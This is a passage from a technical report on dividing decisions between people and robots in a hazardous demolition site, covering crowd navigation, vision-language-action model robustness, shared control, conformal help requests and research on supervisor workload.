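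Muvvala and Lahijanian (2024), in *Admissibility Over Winning*, ranked the robot's options more explicitly. If the robot can be certain of finishing the task, it does so while leaving room for the person to help. If it can't, it avoids any state from which the task would be impossible to finish. If it can't guarantee even that, it acts "hopefully" and assumes that the person won't always make the worst possible move.

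In an example of the ranking, a robot arm had to arrange three objects, and a person could end the task by moving one of them out of its reach. The robot first grasped that object, which could work only if the person had not already moved it away. From then on, the person could delay the task but not make it fail.

CU Boulder's own account, *Robot regret* (2025), describes a robot that completes as much of its task as possible while minimising harm, including harm to people. But the underlying mathematics penalises only the robot's energy use, so the robot takes harm to people into account only if a designer writes it into the task. The grid robot, for example, had instructions to avoid the other player. The "regret" in the title, meaning how much worse a choice turns out than the best alternative, comes from Muvvala's earlier *Let's Collaborate* (2022). The later paper leaves regret-minimising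 admissible strategies to future research.

Suppose the plant-room task includes the rule "never come within a metre of a worker". The robot cannot guarantee this, because a worker can always walk up to it, so it has to rely on workers to keep their distance. Muvvala and Lahijanian warn that a robot in this situation may behave too optimistically, which in the plant room could injure a worker.

The model also assumes that the robot has an exact description of the room and that the worker waits for a turn. With just three objects on a table, it had 11,272 states, and one stage of the calculation took about 24 seconds. The approach is much better suited to slower decisions, such as which pipe to fetch while workers rearrange the pile, than to avoiding a moving body. Commercial use was still a hope when Lahijanian spoke to Mannion in *Making Robot-Human Interactions Safer*.

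### The freezing robot

A robot can also fail by being too cautious. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes planners that find every path forward unsafe once their surroundings become complicated enough. The robot then stops or makes pointless evasive movements, although there is usually a way through.

Growing uncertainty about where people will move is one cause of freezing. The 3.6-metre band around a single worker could close off most of the plant room. Trautman showed that better prediction doesn't solve the problem. Even a robot with a perfect forecast of every person's path will freeze if people are walking towards it shoulder to shoulder, because the forecast leaves no gap. People get through such groups because others make room for them, but the robot's forecast doesn't account for how people would respond to the robot.

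Trautman and Krause's answer was to predict the people and the robot together. Their model starts with a range of likely paths for each person and for the robot, based on recorded movements. It then multiplies the probability of every combination of paths by a factor for each pair at each moment:

*1 − α* exp(−*d* / 2*h*²)

Here *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets the safety margin and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly closeness lowers the factor. The factor is near 1 when they are far apart and falls to 1 − *α* when they meet. Combinations in which everybody shifts a little therefore become the most likely, and the robot follows its part of the most likely one.

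Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Over about three months, they recorded 488 runs in which a robot tried to cross 6 metres of floor. If the robot came within a metre of a person and neither was managing to avoid the other, they stopped it and counted the run as unsafe.

| How the robot chose its path | Unsafe runs |
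|---|---|
| Predicting each person separately | 63% of 126 |
| Expecting cooperation | 28% of 89 |
| Expecting cooperation and predicting people's destinations | 19% of 108 |
| Driving straight ahead and slowing or stopping for people | None, by design |
| A human operator within sight | None in 85 |

The robot that predicted each person separately was so cautious that it became more dangerous, because it often crept along the walls to avoid the crowd and couldn't steer precisely enough to do so safely. The robot that only slowed or stopped was safe, but it made no progress when there were more than 0.55 people per square metre. Above 0.8, the cooperative planners failed consistently too. The human operators did better than the autonomous planners at every density. A member of the test team stayed within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how the crowd behaved.

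Two workers in a room of 20 square metres make a density of only 0.1 people per square metre, but one worker in a narrow gap can block a robot as effectively as a crowd. Workers may also be less able to cooperate than the cafeteria's customers, who could see the robot and step aside. Someone kneeling over a running saw in a protective hood may neither see nor hear it. If the robot counts on this person to move, it will drive towards someone who stays in place. It should expect cooperation only from people who have shown that they've noticed it. Devin and colleagues' estimates of what each person can see could help the robot identify them.

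Other researchers have tried to avoid freezing without relying on cooperation. *Frozone*, a navigation method from 2020, identifies pedestrians who may soon block the robot and steers early around the area where they might do so. It aims only to make freezing rarer in moderately dense crowds. According to the paper, freezing is hard to avoid completely in denser ones. Researchers at MIT counted a gentle touch as safe, so that a robot helping someone to dress could carry on after contact, according to The Robot Report. That standard is reasonable when the robot is handling a sleeve, but not when it is handling a steel pipe with a sharp end.

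The designer also has to set a penalty for waiting, because without one a cautious planner will nearly always select standing still. In the plant room, a robot standing in the exit adds to the workers' radiation dose, so the penalty has to include that dose.

### One network instead of several steps

A vision-language-action model replaces much of this chain with a single neural network that maps images and instructions to motion. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a typical model that takes in an image of the scene, an image from a camera on the robot's wrist, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction. It outputs a short series of small hand movements, each with a command for the gripper.

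Vision-language-action models turn camera images and instructions into movement. They build on networks trained on text and images from the internet, which helps them handle objects and instructions missing from their robot training. Told to "put the short pipe in the container", a robot using such a model could start work without anyone listing the objects in the room or specifying how bad each outcome would be. DoorMan also turned camera images into movement, but only to get through doors.

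Failures are harder to explain in a vision-language-action model than in the six-step chain. In the chain, an engineer can see that the robot misjudged the worker's position or gave too little weight to avoiding a collision. A vision-language-action model need not produce a separate estimate of the worker's position or of the probability that they will step back, so the engineer may see only the wrong movement.

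The model's calculations can also cause a significant delay. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, measured 343 milliseconds per calculation for the π0.5 model on a computer small enough for a robot to carry. Adjustments cut this to 177 milliseconds. A worker walking at 1.5 metres per second covers about 50 centimetres during the longer delay and 27 during the shorter one.

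### Unfamiliar scenes

Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which an arm moves household objects. The best models now complete nearly all of them under normal conditions. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated 40 of the tasks with 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths. The success rates of seven models fell from between 79% and 97% without disturbances to between 40% and 63% with them. Normal scores predicted disturbed scores poorly. Two models that both scored 95% without disturbances fell to 57% and 50%.

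The effect depended heavily on the disturbance. The table gives the share of its normal success rate that a model kept.

| Disturbance | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Something blocks part of the camera's view | 33% | 23–44% |
| Errors in the reported position of the hand | 39% | 29–51% |
| Motion blur | 46% | 2–69% |
| Delayed commands | 48% | 42–59% |

All four are likely in the plant room. A worker or a cloud of dust can block the camera, and radiation can damage the electronics that report the arm's position. An irrelevant extra object did much less harm, and the models kept 78% of their normal success on average.

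Moving the camera can be even worse. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that models were most vulnerable to changes in the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) reports that success fell from over 90% to below 30% in some camera tests. An engineer can keep the viewpoint and starting position fixed for an arm bolted to a bench, but a robot on wheels stops in a slightly different place for every pipe, so both may change on each trip.

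This weakness may be largely fixable. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) traces most of the loss from visual changes to how the models represent space, and reports that correcting this gave the best results so far with unfamiliar viewpoints. But *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) found in tests of nine models that training on altered images does not help with faults that leave the image unchanged, such as a motor that responds too weakly. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) similarly found that some levels of error in the arm's movements caused severe failures.

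These tests took place in simulation and mostly measured whether the robot completed its task. A robot can complete a task and still hit things on the way. π0.5 had the highest normal score in Chen and colleagues' tests, at 97%. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) reports that it avoided collisions in only 23.1% of attempts in a different set of simulated tasks with obstacles. Adding software that corrects unsafe movements raised the collision-avoidance rate to 91.2%.

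Moving obstacles were harder to avoid. In Agarwal's simulations, a similar correction reduced collisions from 65.6% of attempts to 27.3%, and the robot finished without a collision in 50.4% of attempts, up from 29.4%. The obstacles in those tests were objects, whereas *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) includes tasks in which the arm works beside a simulated person, which is closer to a collaborative robot's work.

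### Recognising danger

Besides avoiding obstacles, a robot needs to recognise that some actions are dangerous even when nothing is in the way. Google DeepMind's report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) calls this "semantic safety" and treats it as one layer of protection, alongside separate systems for avoiding collisions. The ASIMOV-2.0 test measures semantic safety with text, images and video. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) explains that the test's injury scenarios are based on reports from a sample of about 100 American hospitals.

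*Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that Google's models showed a strong understanding of physical safety on the earlier version of the test. It also reports that manipulative instructions can worsen a model's safety judgments, and that further training can reduce this effect.

Understanding that a steel pipe shouldn't touch a live cable is easier than seeing that it is about to touch one. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, 2026) tested the second ability in three models, using video clips of a robot that was clear of its surroundings, already touching something or about to collide. The best model scored 56% at telling these categories apart, on a measure that penalises both missed dangers and false alarms and weights each category equally. An expert human scored 74% on the same clips.

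The models were consistently worse at judging contact between the robot and its surroundings than the risk of touching a person. In the plant room, those surroundings include the cable and the weakened pipe support overhead. Adding depth measurements didn't reliably help, because the models often failed to relate them to the position of the robot's body. The expert's own score suggests that the clips sometimes didn't show enough to settle the question. A better model using the same cameras might therefore still miss a collision that a distance sensor on the arm would detect.

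## Dividing decisions between people and the robot

Sensors, predictions and learned models all make mistakes, so designers usually leave some decisions with a person. The person can approve each plan before the robot moves, or steer at the same time as the robot. The two can also take turns in control, or the robot can work alone and ask for help when it is unsure.

| Arrangement | Rule | Who can start a change | Typical failure |
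|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | The robot proposes a plan and moves only after a person accepts it | The person, by editing, rejecting or interrupting | The plan has a flaw that the screen doesn't show |
| Blending | The motors receive a weighted average of two commands | Both, all the time | Two safe commands average into an unsafe one |
| Switching | One side has full control at any moment | The person, the robot or either, depending on the design | Control passes to somebody who isn't ready |
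| Asking for help | The robot acts alone unless its uncertainty is too high | The robot | The robot is wrong but not uncertain |

One robot can use several of these ways of dividing decisions. The plant-room supervisor might approve the choice of pipe, steer jointly with the robot through the doorway and answer its questions in between.

### Approving a plan

Electric-car batteries vary so much between makes and years that a fixed program for taking them apart soon goes out of date. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a person types what to remove and two robot arms do the work. If the person asks only for a battery cell, the system adds the screws and cables that have to come off first. The arms don't move until the person has checked the list and pressed "Go".

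Camera software lists the visible parts and their positions as text. A language model drafts six plans from that text, and a second call to the same model picks the first draft that satisfies the ordering rules. An ordinary program then deletes any part in the chosen plan that isn't on the camera software's list, in case the language model has included a part that doesn't exist.

The researchers tested this on 600 written requests, three times each. The whole sequence was correct in 82.4% of runs, compared with 76.1% for a single draft without checks. Average planning time rose from 5.6 to 32.7 seconds. The person approving the plans would have to catch the errors in the other 17.6%.

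In a small pilot, seven people who had never controlled a robot typed two requests each, one per arm. They approved all 14 plans as matching what they wanted, and pressed "Go" after 198 seconds on average. An expert who chose three parts and typed in their coordinates by hand averaged about 300 seconds over three runs.

The time saving is hard to interpret because the expert was one person doing a somewhat different job, and the seven novices never tried another interface. Some of the saving may have come from not typing coordinates. The perfect score does not rule out the 19% error rate found in the larger test, because a planner that fails that often would still get 14 out of 14 in about one pilot in twenty.

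Erdogan and colleagues also acknowledge that their checks cover only text. The software can confirm that a screw comes before a cell, but not that the arm can reach the screw without hitting something. A person who reads only the list can miss that collision too. In the plant room, a supervisor who approves "short pipe by the valve, then container" has not knowingly approved a route behind a kneeling worker unless the screen shows it.

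Approvals also go out of date. A worker may kneel down in the robot's route half a minute after the supervisor accepts it. One solution is to cancel the approval when a condition it depends on fails. Software like that of Devin and colleagues checks such conditions while a plan runs.

Approving several steps at once saves time but makes this problem worse, because the later steps rely on older information about the room. Approving every step separately could expose workers to more radiation. If the two workers had to wait in the plant room for 198 seconds while somebody prepared each plan, each would receive almost 0.03 millisieverts per plan.

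The battery system lets the operator dictate the full order of steps, name a few of them, or give only the goal. The operator can also interrupt a running sequence with a new request. This flexibility suits demolition, where the supervisor may have a strong view about one dangerous pipe but not about the others.

### When two safe commands make a collision

Approval is too slow for steering, where commands change many times a second. Shared control instead combines the person's command and the robot's at the same moment. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) gives wheelchairs, cars and forklifts as examples. The usual method is a weighted average, known as linear blending:

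*u = (1 − a) u_human + a u_robot*

Here *u* is the command that reaches the motors and *a*, between 0 and 1, is the robot's share of that command. At *a* = 0 the person is teleoperating, and at *a* = 1 the robot drives itself. Many systems change *a* during operation, for example by raising it when the software assigns a higher probability to its prediction of what the person wants.

Averaging the operator's and the robot's commands can fail badly when there are two good ways around an obstacle. Suppose the plant-room robot is driving at 1 metre per second towards a post 2 metres ahead, which it can clear by moving 0.6 metres to either side. The operator steers left at 0.6 metres per second, and the robot's planner steers right at the same speed. If left is negative, equal blending gives a sideways speed of 0.5 × (−0.6) + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0, so the robot drives straight into the post. Either command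 alone would have moved it 1.2 metres to the side, twice as far as necessary.

Adjusting the weights a little doesn't help. The blended sideways speed is 0.6 × (2*a* − 1) metres per second, and the robot has two seconds to move 0.6 metres sideways, so it hits the post at every value of *a* between 0.25 and 0.75. The blend is safe only if one side gets more than three-quarters of the weight.

Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, attributes the failure to the formula's assumption that the operator and the robot each have only one possible future. The formula therefore cannot detect when they have picked different sides of an obstacle. Trautman adds that it can be very hard to predict when a blend will fail this way, which makes the fault difficult to find in testing.

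A poor link makes disagreement more likely. In one of Trautman's thought experiments, a remote operator notices that a gap is about to close and steers right, but the command arrives late. Because the software gives less weight to older commands, it relies more on its own plan to go through the gap, even though the operator is right.

### Working out what the person wants

The simplest fix is a guard that ignores any human command that would cause a collision. This protects a distracted operator but can also discard useful information. Trautman describes a robot in a crowded hallway whose operator hears a lift arriving and steers towards it, expecting the crowd to clear. The guard rejects the command because people are still in the way, and the robot gets stuck at the edge of the crowd. In the plant room, a supervisor may likewise have heard over the radio that a worker is about to leave.

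A gentler approach changes the person's command only when it would make a collision inevitable. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) classes this as indirect blending, in which the final command is the solution to an optimisation problem rather than an average. Such a robot would let the operator go left at the post.

Other methods try to infer the person's goal before helping with it. Song, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trajectron V2*, use Bayes' rule:

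*p(i | u, c) ∝ p(u | i) p(i | c)*

Here *i* is the intention, *u* is the command and *c* is the surroundings. The last factor is how likely the intention was before the command, given the surroundings and the person's past movements. The factor before it is how likely a person with that intention is to give this command, allowing for slips and a noisy joystick.

Suppose the software initially estimates a 70% chance that the operator wants to pass the post on the right and a 30% chance on the left. The operator then pushes the joystick left, which people do 90% of the time when they want to go left and 10% of the time, by mistake, when they want to go right. Multiplying each initial estimate by the chance of a left push gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for the left route and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for the right. The probability that the operator wants to go left is now 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%,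 so the robot helps the operator pass on the left.

Song and colleagues tested their method with 26 novices, who drove a simulated robot around obstacles with four arrow keys. Each person did 20 trials with every method.

| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 94.6% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Older goal inference, with forces pushing away from obstacles | 94.2% | 5.8% | 0% |
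| Robot Trajectron V2 | 97.3% | 0% | 2.7% |

The older method inferred the goal but still did slightly worse than no assistance. It sometimes mistook a nearby object for the goal and pulled the robot towards it. In narrow passages, its repelling forces made the robot bounce, and participants overcorrected. They also felt less safe with it than without assistance, although collision rates were nearly equal.

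The newer method prevented every collision, but it sometimes overrode participants until they had used all 100 permitted inputs, leaving that trial of the game unfinished. In the plant room, the software might keep driving the robot forward while a supervisor is trying to back it out of the exit. The experiment also used only stationary obstacles and no people.

### Taking over and handing back

Switching avoids averaging. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) treats it as a special case of blending in which either the person or the robot receives all the weight, so *a* is always 0 or 1. The robot would pass the post on one side or the other, but the designer has to decide who may change *a*, and when.

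In some designs, only the operator can switch control between person and robot. In others, the robot takes over when the operator is about to cause an accident, or gives up control when its own performance drops. Under mixed initiative, either side may take over a task from the other. *Human-Robot Interaction via a Joint-Initiative Supervised Autonomy (JISA) Framework* (Sidaoui, Daher and Asmar, 2021) distinguishes mixed initiative from adjustable autonomy, in which the operator, the robot or an outside party changes how independently the robot works. Tasks then move between person and robot, and the robot returns to full autonomy only once certain conditions are met.

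The first seconds after control switches between a person and a machine are the most dangerous. Trautman describes a driver who looks up from a phone, wrongly believes that the self-driving car is about to crash and jerks the wheel. If the car hands over full control at the first touch, a safe situation becomes an accident. The plant-room supervisor could make the same mistake after glancing back from another screen, and would also be reacting to a picture that is a second old.

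A robot handing control to a supervisor should keep control until the supervisor confirms the takeover, and it should have a safe fallback action if no confirmation comes. Otherwise, a robot whose planner fails while the radio link is down could be left holding a pipe in the air with no one in control. The supervisor also needs to see what the arm is holding and what it was about to do, because taking over in the middle of a lift is harder than starting one.

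### Help that either side can start

Sidaoui and colleagues proposed an arrangement where the robot keeps doing all the work and a human supervisor only assists. They call it joint initiative because either one can initiate the assistance. The robot asks for help when a measure of its confidence drops, or after an event such as losing a sensor. The supervisor can also step in unasked to correct what the robot senses, plans or does.

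The robot should be able to ask for help, and the person should be able to step in without being asked. If the robot couldn't ask, the person would have to watch it closely all the time. If the person could only respond to requests, nobody would correct the errors the robot doesn't detect, such as when its laser scanner misses a transparent obstacle. In experiments with jigsaw puzzles, letting either one start help gave better results than full autonomy or help only at the robot's request. These results may not carry over to dangerous workplaces, because a wrong puzzle piece is harmless and the supervisor had time to notice it.

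The designer must also decide what the robot does if nobody answers. Sidaoui and colleagues list several options: wait, ask again, treat the request as approved or declined after a set time, or set it aside and do something else. Treating silence as approval puts the robot at level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which is a poor choice when the request is about a route behind a worker and the link can drop out. Setting the pipe aside and fetching another lets the robot keep working without taking that risk, provided it can fetch the other pipe without having to ask again.

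### Asking with a statistical guarantee

A robot needs some threshold for asking for help, and a language model's own confidence is a poor basis for it because such models are often confidently wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a system that addresses this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that measures how far to trust a model's confidence by checking it against past examples.

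In KnowNo, a language model suggests four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1, and KnowNo removes the options whose confidence is too low. If one option is left, the robot carries it out, and if several are left, it asks a person to choose.

The software sets the cut-off using *N* example situations in which people have marked the right answer. It scores each one as 1 minus the model's confidence in the right answer, so a high score means the model did badly. The designer picks an acceptable error rate, *ε*. The software sorts the scores from lowest to highest, takes the one at position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up, and calls it *q*. It keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − *q*.

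With 99 examples and an error rate of 10%, *q* is the 90th score. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of 0.2 or more. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.55 for the short pipe by the valve, 0.30 for the long pipe by the rack and less than 0.2 for everything else. Two options remain, so the robot asks which pipe the supervisor means.

The guarantee follows from ranking the scores. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th example's score, in which case the right option stays in the set. This holds however bad the language model is, because a worse model leaves more options in the set and the robot asks for help more often. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes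 the size of the set as a statistical rule for seeking help, in contrast to an uncalibrated confidence threshold.

Ren and colleagues extended the method to tasks with several steps by scoring each sequence on its worst step. They used 400 examples, which took about four hours to label for the multi-step tasks. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, which were only partly described to it. The arm achieved 74% success against a target of 75%, compared with 38% without help, but it asked for help in 92% of trials.

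A guarantee of this kind may sound stronger to a worker near the robot than it is. It limits only the overall share of errors across situations, so the errors could all fall in the most dangerous ones. The worst case is a set containing a single wrong option, because the robot then proceeds without asking.

Lower error rates also require more examples. For an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the formula requires at least 999. With fewer, the robot can't rule anything out, so it asks a person every time. Rare dangers would also have to appear in the examples as often as they occur on the site, so a falling pipe support might hardly ever appear.

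The guarantee also covers only the choice of action. Ren and colleagues assumed that the description of the scene was correct, that the robot could carry out any action it chose and that the person answered faithfully. In a kitchen test, KnowNo chose an acceptable plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of tasks.

### Newer ways of asking

In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) addressed the assumption that the robot can carry out its choice. Their software samples ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes it in words. A vision-language model, which handles images as well as text, compares the descriptions with the instruction. Conformal prediction then removes the unlikely options from a list that always includes "none of the above".

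If one movement remains, the robot performs it. If there are several options, it asks a question, such as which bin the person meant. If only "none of the above" is left, it asks the person to guide the arm, and later learns from the correction. People can therefore give different help for an unclear order than for a task the robot can't do. In a test with a cup and two bins, people had to guide the robot for 6% of its steps, compared with 10% when they watched and stepped in as they saw fit. The final success rate matched the 85% target, but the method assumes that the predicted outcomes are right.

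Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, set the threshold by counting failures of the whole task. Their software estimates how far each movement is from what an expert would do and requests help if the estimate exceeds the threshold. They ran a set of practice tasks at many possible thresholds, kept the thresholds with so few failures that chance was an unlikely explanation, and then picked the one with the fewest requests for help.

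In simulation, the method met 11 of 12 success targets. One model's average success rose from 62.8% to 72.0%, but this took expert help at 49% of its decision points. Equally frequent help at random moments gave only 65.5% success, so the timing of the requests mattered. The expert was another trained program that answered instantly. A human supervisor who had to help with half of a robot's decisions would be close to driving it.

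### When the site stops resembling the tests

All these guarantees depend on the robot working in conditions similar to those in which its designers calibrated it. *INSIGHT* (2025), which tested help requests for vision-language-action models, treated new object positions and unfamiliar objects as departures from those conditions. In a plant room under demolition, nearly every pipe is unfamiliar and in a new position.

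Dangerous sites also make the assumption less likely to hold for other reasons. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that changing surroundings, operators' behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors all weaken the guarantee once a robot is in use. Radiation speeds up the wear, and dust changes what the cameras record. Successive images are also closely related, so an hour of dusty footage doesn't provide thousands of independent examples.

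Suppose engineers calibrate the robot in a clean mock-up, where the right option falls below the cut-off and is ruled out in 10% of cases. In dust, this might happen in 30% of cases, but the robot's documentation would still state that the right option is kept in 90%. The robot might even ask fewer questions if the dust led the model to assign high confidence to the wrong pipe.

*When Environments Shift* (2026) explains that a variant called robust conformal prediction keeps its guarantee as long as conditions differ from those used for calibration by no more than a chosen amount. Somebody has to choose that amount, and for a room that nobody has seen since the 1970s, any figure would be partly a guess. Allowing for a larger difference leaves the robot with more options, so it asks people more questions.

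Recalibrating on site is the more direct answer, but it is difficult where people work. Liu and colleagues need fresh practice runs every time the robot adds corrections to its memory, and they restart each task from the same position for every limit they try. This is possible in a simulator but not in demolition, where a crew can't put a cut pipe back on the wall. The runs must also be allowed to fail, which is acceptable only in a mock-up or an empty room. On site, the guarantee is best used to reduce needless questions about which pipe to fetch, not as evidence that the robot may pass close to a worker.

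### Who keeps clear of whom

Deciding who moves out of whose way involves the workers more than the supervisor. Most designs make the robot responsible, so it slows down, waits or goes around the workers, who carry on as if it weren't there. The alternative is to tell the workers exactly where the robot is going and let them choose where to stand.

A mixed-reality headset, which overlays computer graphics on the wearer's view of the room, could do this by marking the robot's path on the floor. This should help because a robot's movements over the next few seconds are much easier to predict than a person's. In the earlier calculation, the robot had to avoid a band 3.6 metres wide to be fairly sure of missing one worker three seconds later. A robot 0.8 metres wide that strays by up to 10 centimetres on either side needs a strip only 1 metre wide. Workers who can see the strip can still use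 most of the floor, and the robot is less likely to freeze.

A marked path is useful only if the robot keeps to it, so for those few seconds the robot may stop but not swerve. Marking the path also shifts part of the burden onto the people in danger. A worker halfway through a cut has to notice the marking, understand it and stop, and a missed warning could later look like the worker's fault.

Sidaoui and colleagues used an augmented-reality display, which also overlays graphics on the real scene, to let a person correct the map that a robot was building. This approach cut mapping time by about half compared with traditional methods. This is good evidence that people can use such a display to spot a robot's errors. However, the person's only job was to supervise the robot, so the result is weak evidence about whether the display helps people stay out of a robot's way while concentrating on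 another job.

Smoke, noise and protective suits would all make the warnings less reliable. Headsets generally use cameras to work out where they are, so thick dust can shift the marked path or make it disappear. If a saw and a hood keep a worker from hearing or seeing the robot, they may also keep the worker from noticing a warning, and a headset may not fit under the hood. A worker can feel a vibrating alert without seeing or hearing it, but it can signal little more than that the robot is near, and the saw's own vibration may mask it.

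Suits also slow people down. If a kneeling worker needs four seconds to free the saw and stand up, a robot travelling at 1 metre per second must warn the worker from at least 4 metres away. At a quarter of that speed, 1 metre would be enough. Precise warnings therefore work in a small room only if the robot moves slowly.

The most serious weakness is that the floor looks clear when the warning display fails. A worker who has learned to rely on the markings may step back into the robot's path if the display loses its connection. The headset would need to show constantly that it is working, and the robot would have to treat anyone whose headset drops out as unwarned. Even when the display works, the robot should stop for a worker who stays in its path, since the worker may have seen the warning but be unable to move.

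## What happens to the human supervisor as the robot decides more

A supervisor who chooses every pipe has to keep watching the plant room. If the robot chooses the pipes and asks only when it is unsure, the supervisor may have nothing to do for most of an hour and then have a few seconds to prevent an injury. People are bad at this kind of job, for reasons psychologists knew long before robots could make decisions.

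### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about operators in industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that automation leaves people with two tasks: checking that the machine is working properly, and taking over when it isn't. Taking over requires the manual skill to steady the process and the knowledge to diagnose the fault, and both fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Someone who only watches gradually loses this skill, and then has to take over when the process is already behaving abnormally.

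Checking is no easier, because even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour, according to studies Bainbridge cited. The blog post *Ironies of automation* (2020) applies this passage to drivers who must take over from a self-driving car in an emergency.

Operators also need time to understand what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. The plant-room supervisor may have only seconds to do this, over a radio link.

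Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around the robot, what it means and what will happen next. A supervisor with good situation awareness sees a worker kneeling at a valve, realises that the robot's route passes behind them, and expects them to step back when they finish cutting. A supervisor who has just looked up from another screen may see the worker but not realise that the robot will pass behind them or expect them to step back.

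People with less to do don't always become less aware, since they could use the spare attention to watch more carefully. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, found that drivers' awareness was lower than in manual driving when they turned to other tasks. How often they do so is less clear. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior*, note that some earlier studies found many more glances away from the road with the automation on, while others didn't.

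### The taller the tree

More automation improves performance while the automation works but makes things worse when it fails. This pattern is called the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the further it falls. The best-known measurement of this trade-off is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

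Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked these from least to most automated and calculated the correlation between rank and people's results, on a scale from −1 to 1. Routine performance usually improved with more automation (average correlation 0.51), but people tended to perform worse when the automation broke down and they had to do the task by hand (−0.34). Their situation awareness also tended to be lower with more automation (−0.29). Workload tended to fall, but the results varied between experiments.

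The pattern was much stronger in six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects the action. The averages were 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown, although not all six experiments measured both. The researchers attribute this to people staying aware of the situation when they choose the action themselves. In the plant room, the equivalent step is from software that marks the pipes on a screen to software that picks one.

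The evidence has weak points. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured what happened after a breakdown, and the participants in nearly all of them were students. The rankings also reflected only whether a difference was statistically significant, not how large it was.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested the prediction with expert operators in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant and reported no such trade-off. Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment did not properly test the prediction. The dispute leaves open how far training protects people, so it doesn't justify assuming that a trained supervisor will recover quickly. Neither side tested the supervision of robots that work beside people.

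### How many robots one person can supervise

A supervisor with time to spare may not keep it for long, because an employer can use it to add robots. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise, and a simple formula estimates it:

*fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1*

Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops too far. Interaction time is how long the person needs to restore that performance. If a robot can run alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the person can attend to four others in the meantime, so the fan-out, or number of robots one person can supervise, is 120/30 + 1 = 5. If hard terrain cuts neglect time to 20 seconds, the fan-out falls to 20/30 + 1, or about 1.7. A second robot would then spend part of its time waiting for help.

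Five robots is the most one person can supervise, because at 30 seconds each they fill the whole 150-second cycle and leave no free time. This limit also assumes that the robots need help one at a time. *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue* notes that simultaneous demands from several robots lead to bottlenecks. If all five stop at once, the last one waits two minutes for the supervisor.

The supervisor also loses situation awareness with each switch between robots. If the supervisor needs 15 seconds to work out what a robot has been doing before starting to help it, interaction time rises to 45 seconds and fan-out falls to about 3.7.

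Neglect time normally measures how well the work is going, not how safe people are. A robot may be able to carry pipes for two minutes without attention but still have to stop within a second when a worker stumbles. If the supervisor's attention is all that protects this worker, the robot's neglect time is close to zero and the supervisor can't look after a second robot. With a two-second radio delay, the supervisor can't stop even one robot in time.

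### What an operator adds to a search

In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson and colleagues measured what a supervisor contributes. They worked with the team from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, that had tied with CERBERUS on points in the underground competition. Four of their 16 missions were earlier hour-long runs in natural caves, without a comparison group. In the caves, operators steered robots by hand for less than nine minutes in total, mostly to send them into new areas, and this led to two extra finds.

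The other 12 missions formed six pairs. Two experts, each with experience of about 100 runs, took turns supervising three or four ground robots, which had 30 minutes to find 16 objects on an outdoor course. After each supervised mission, the same expert watched the robots search the same course without help, except that the expert still confirmed their finds because the detectors raised many false alarms. Safety staff followed every robot with an emergency stop.

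| Result | With an operator | Robots deciding alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Average time to the first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average time before the operator opened a robot's report | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from opening a report to submitting it | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |
| Safety events | 2 | 3 |

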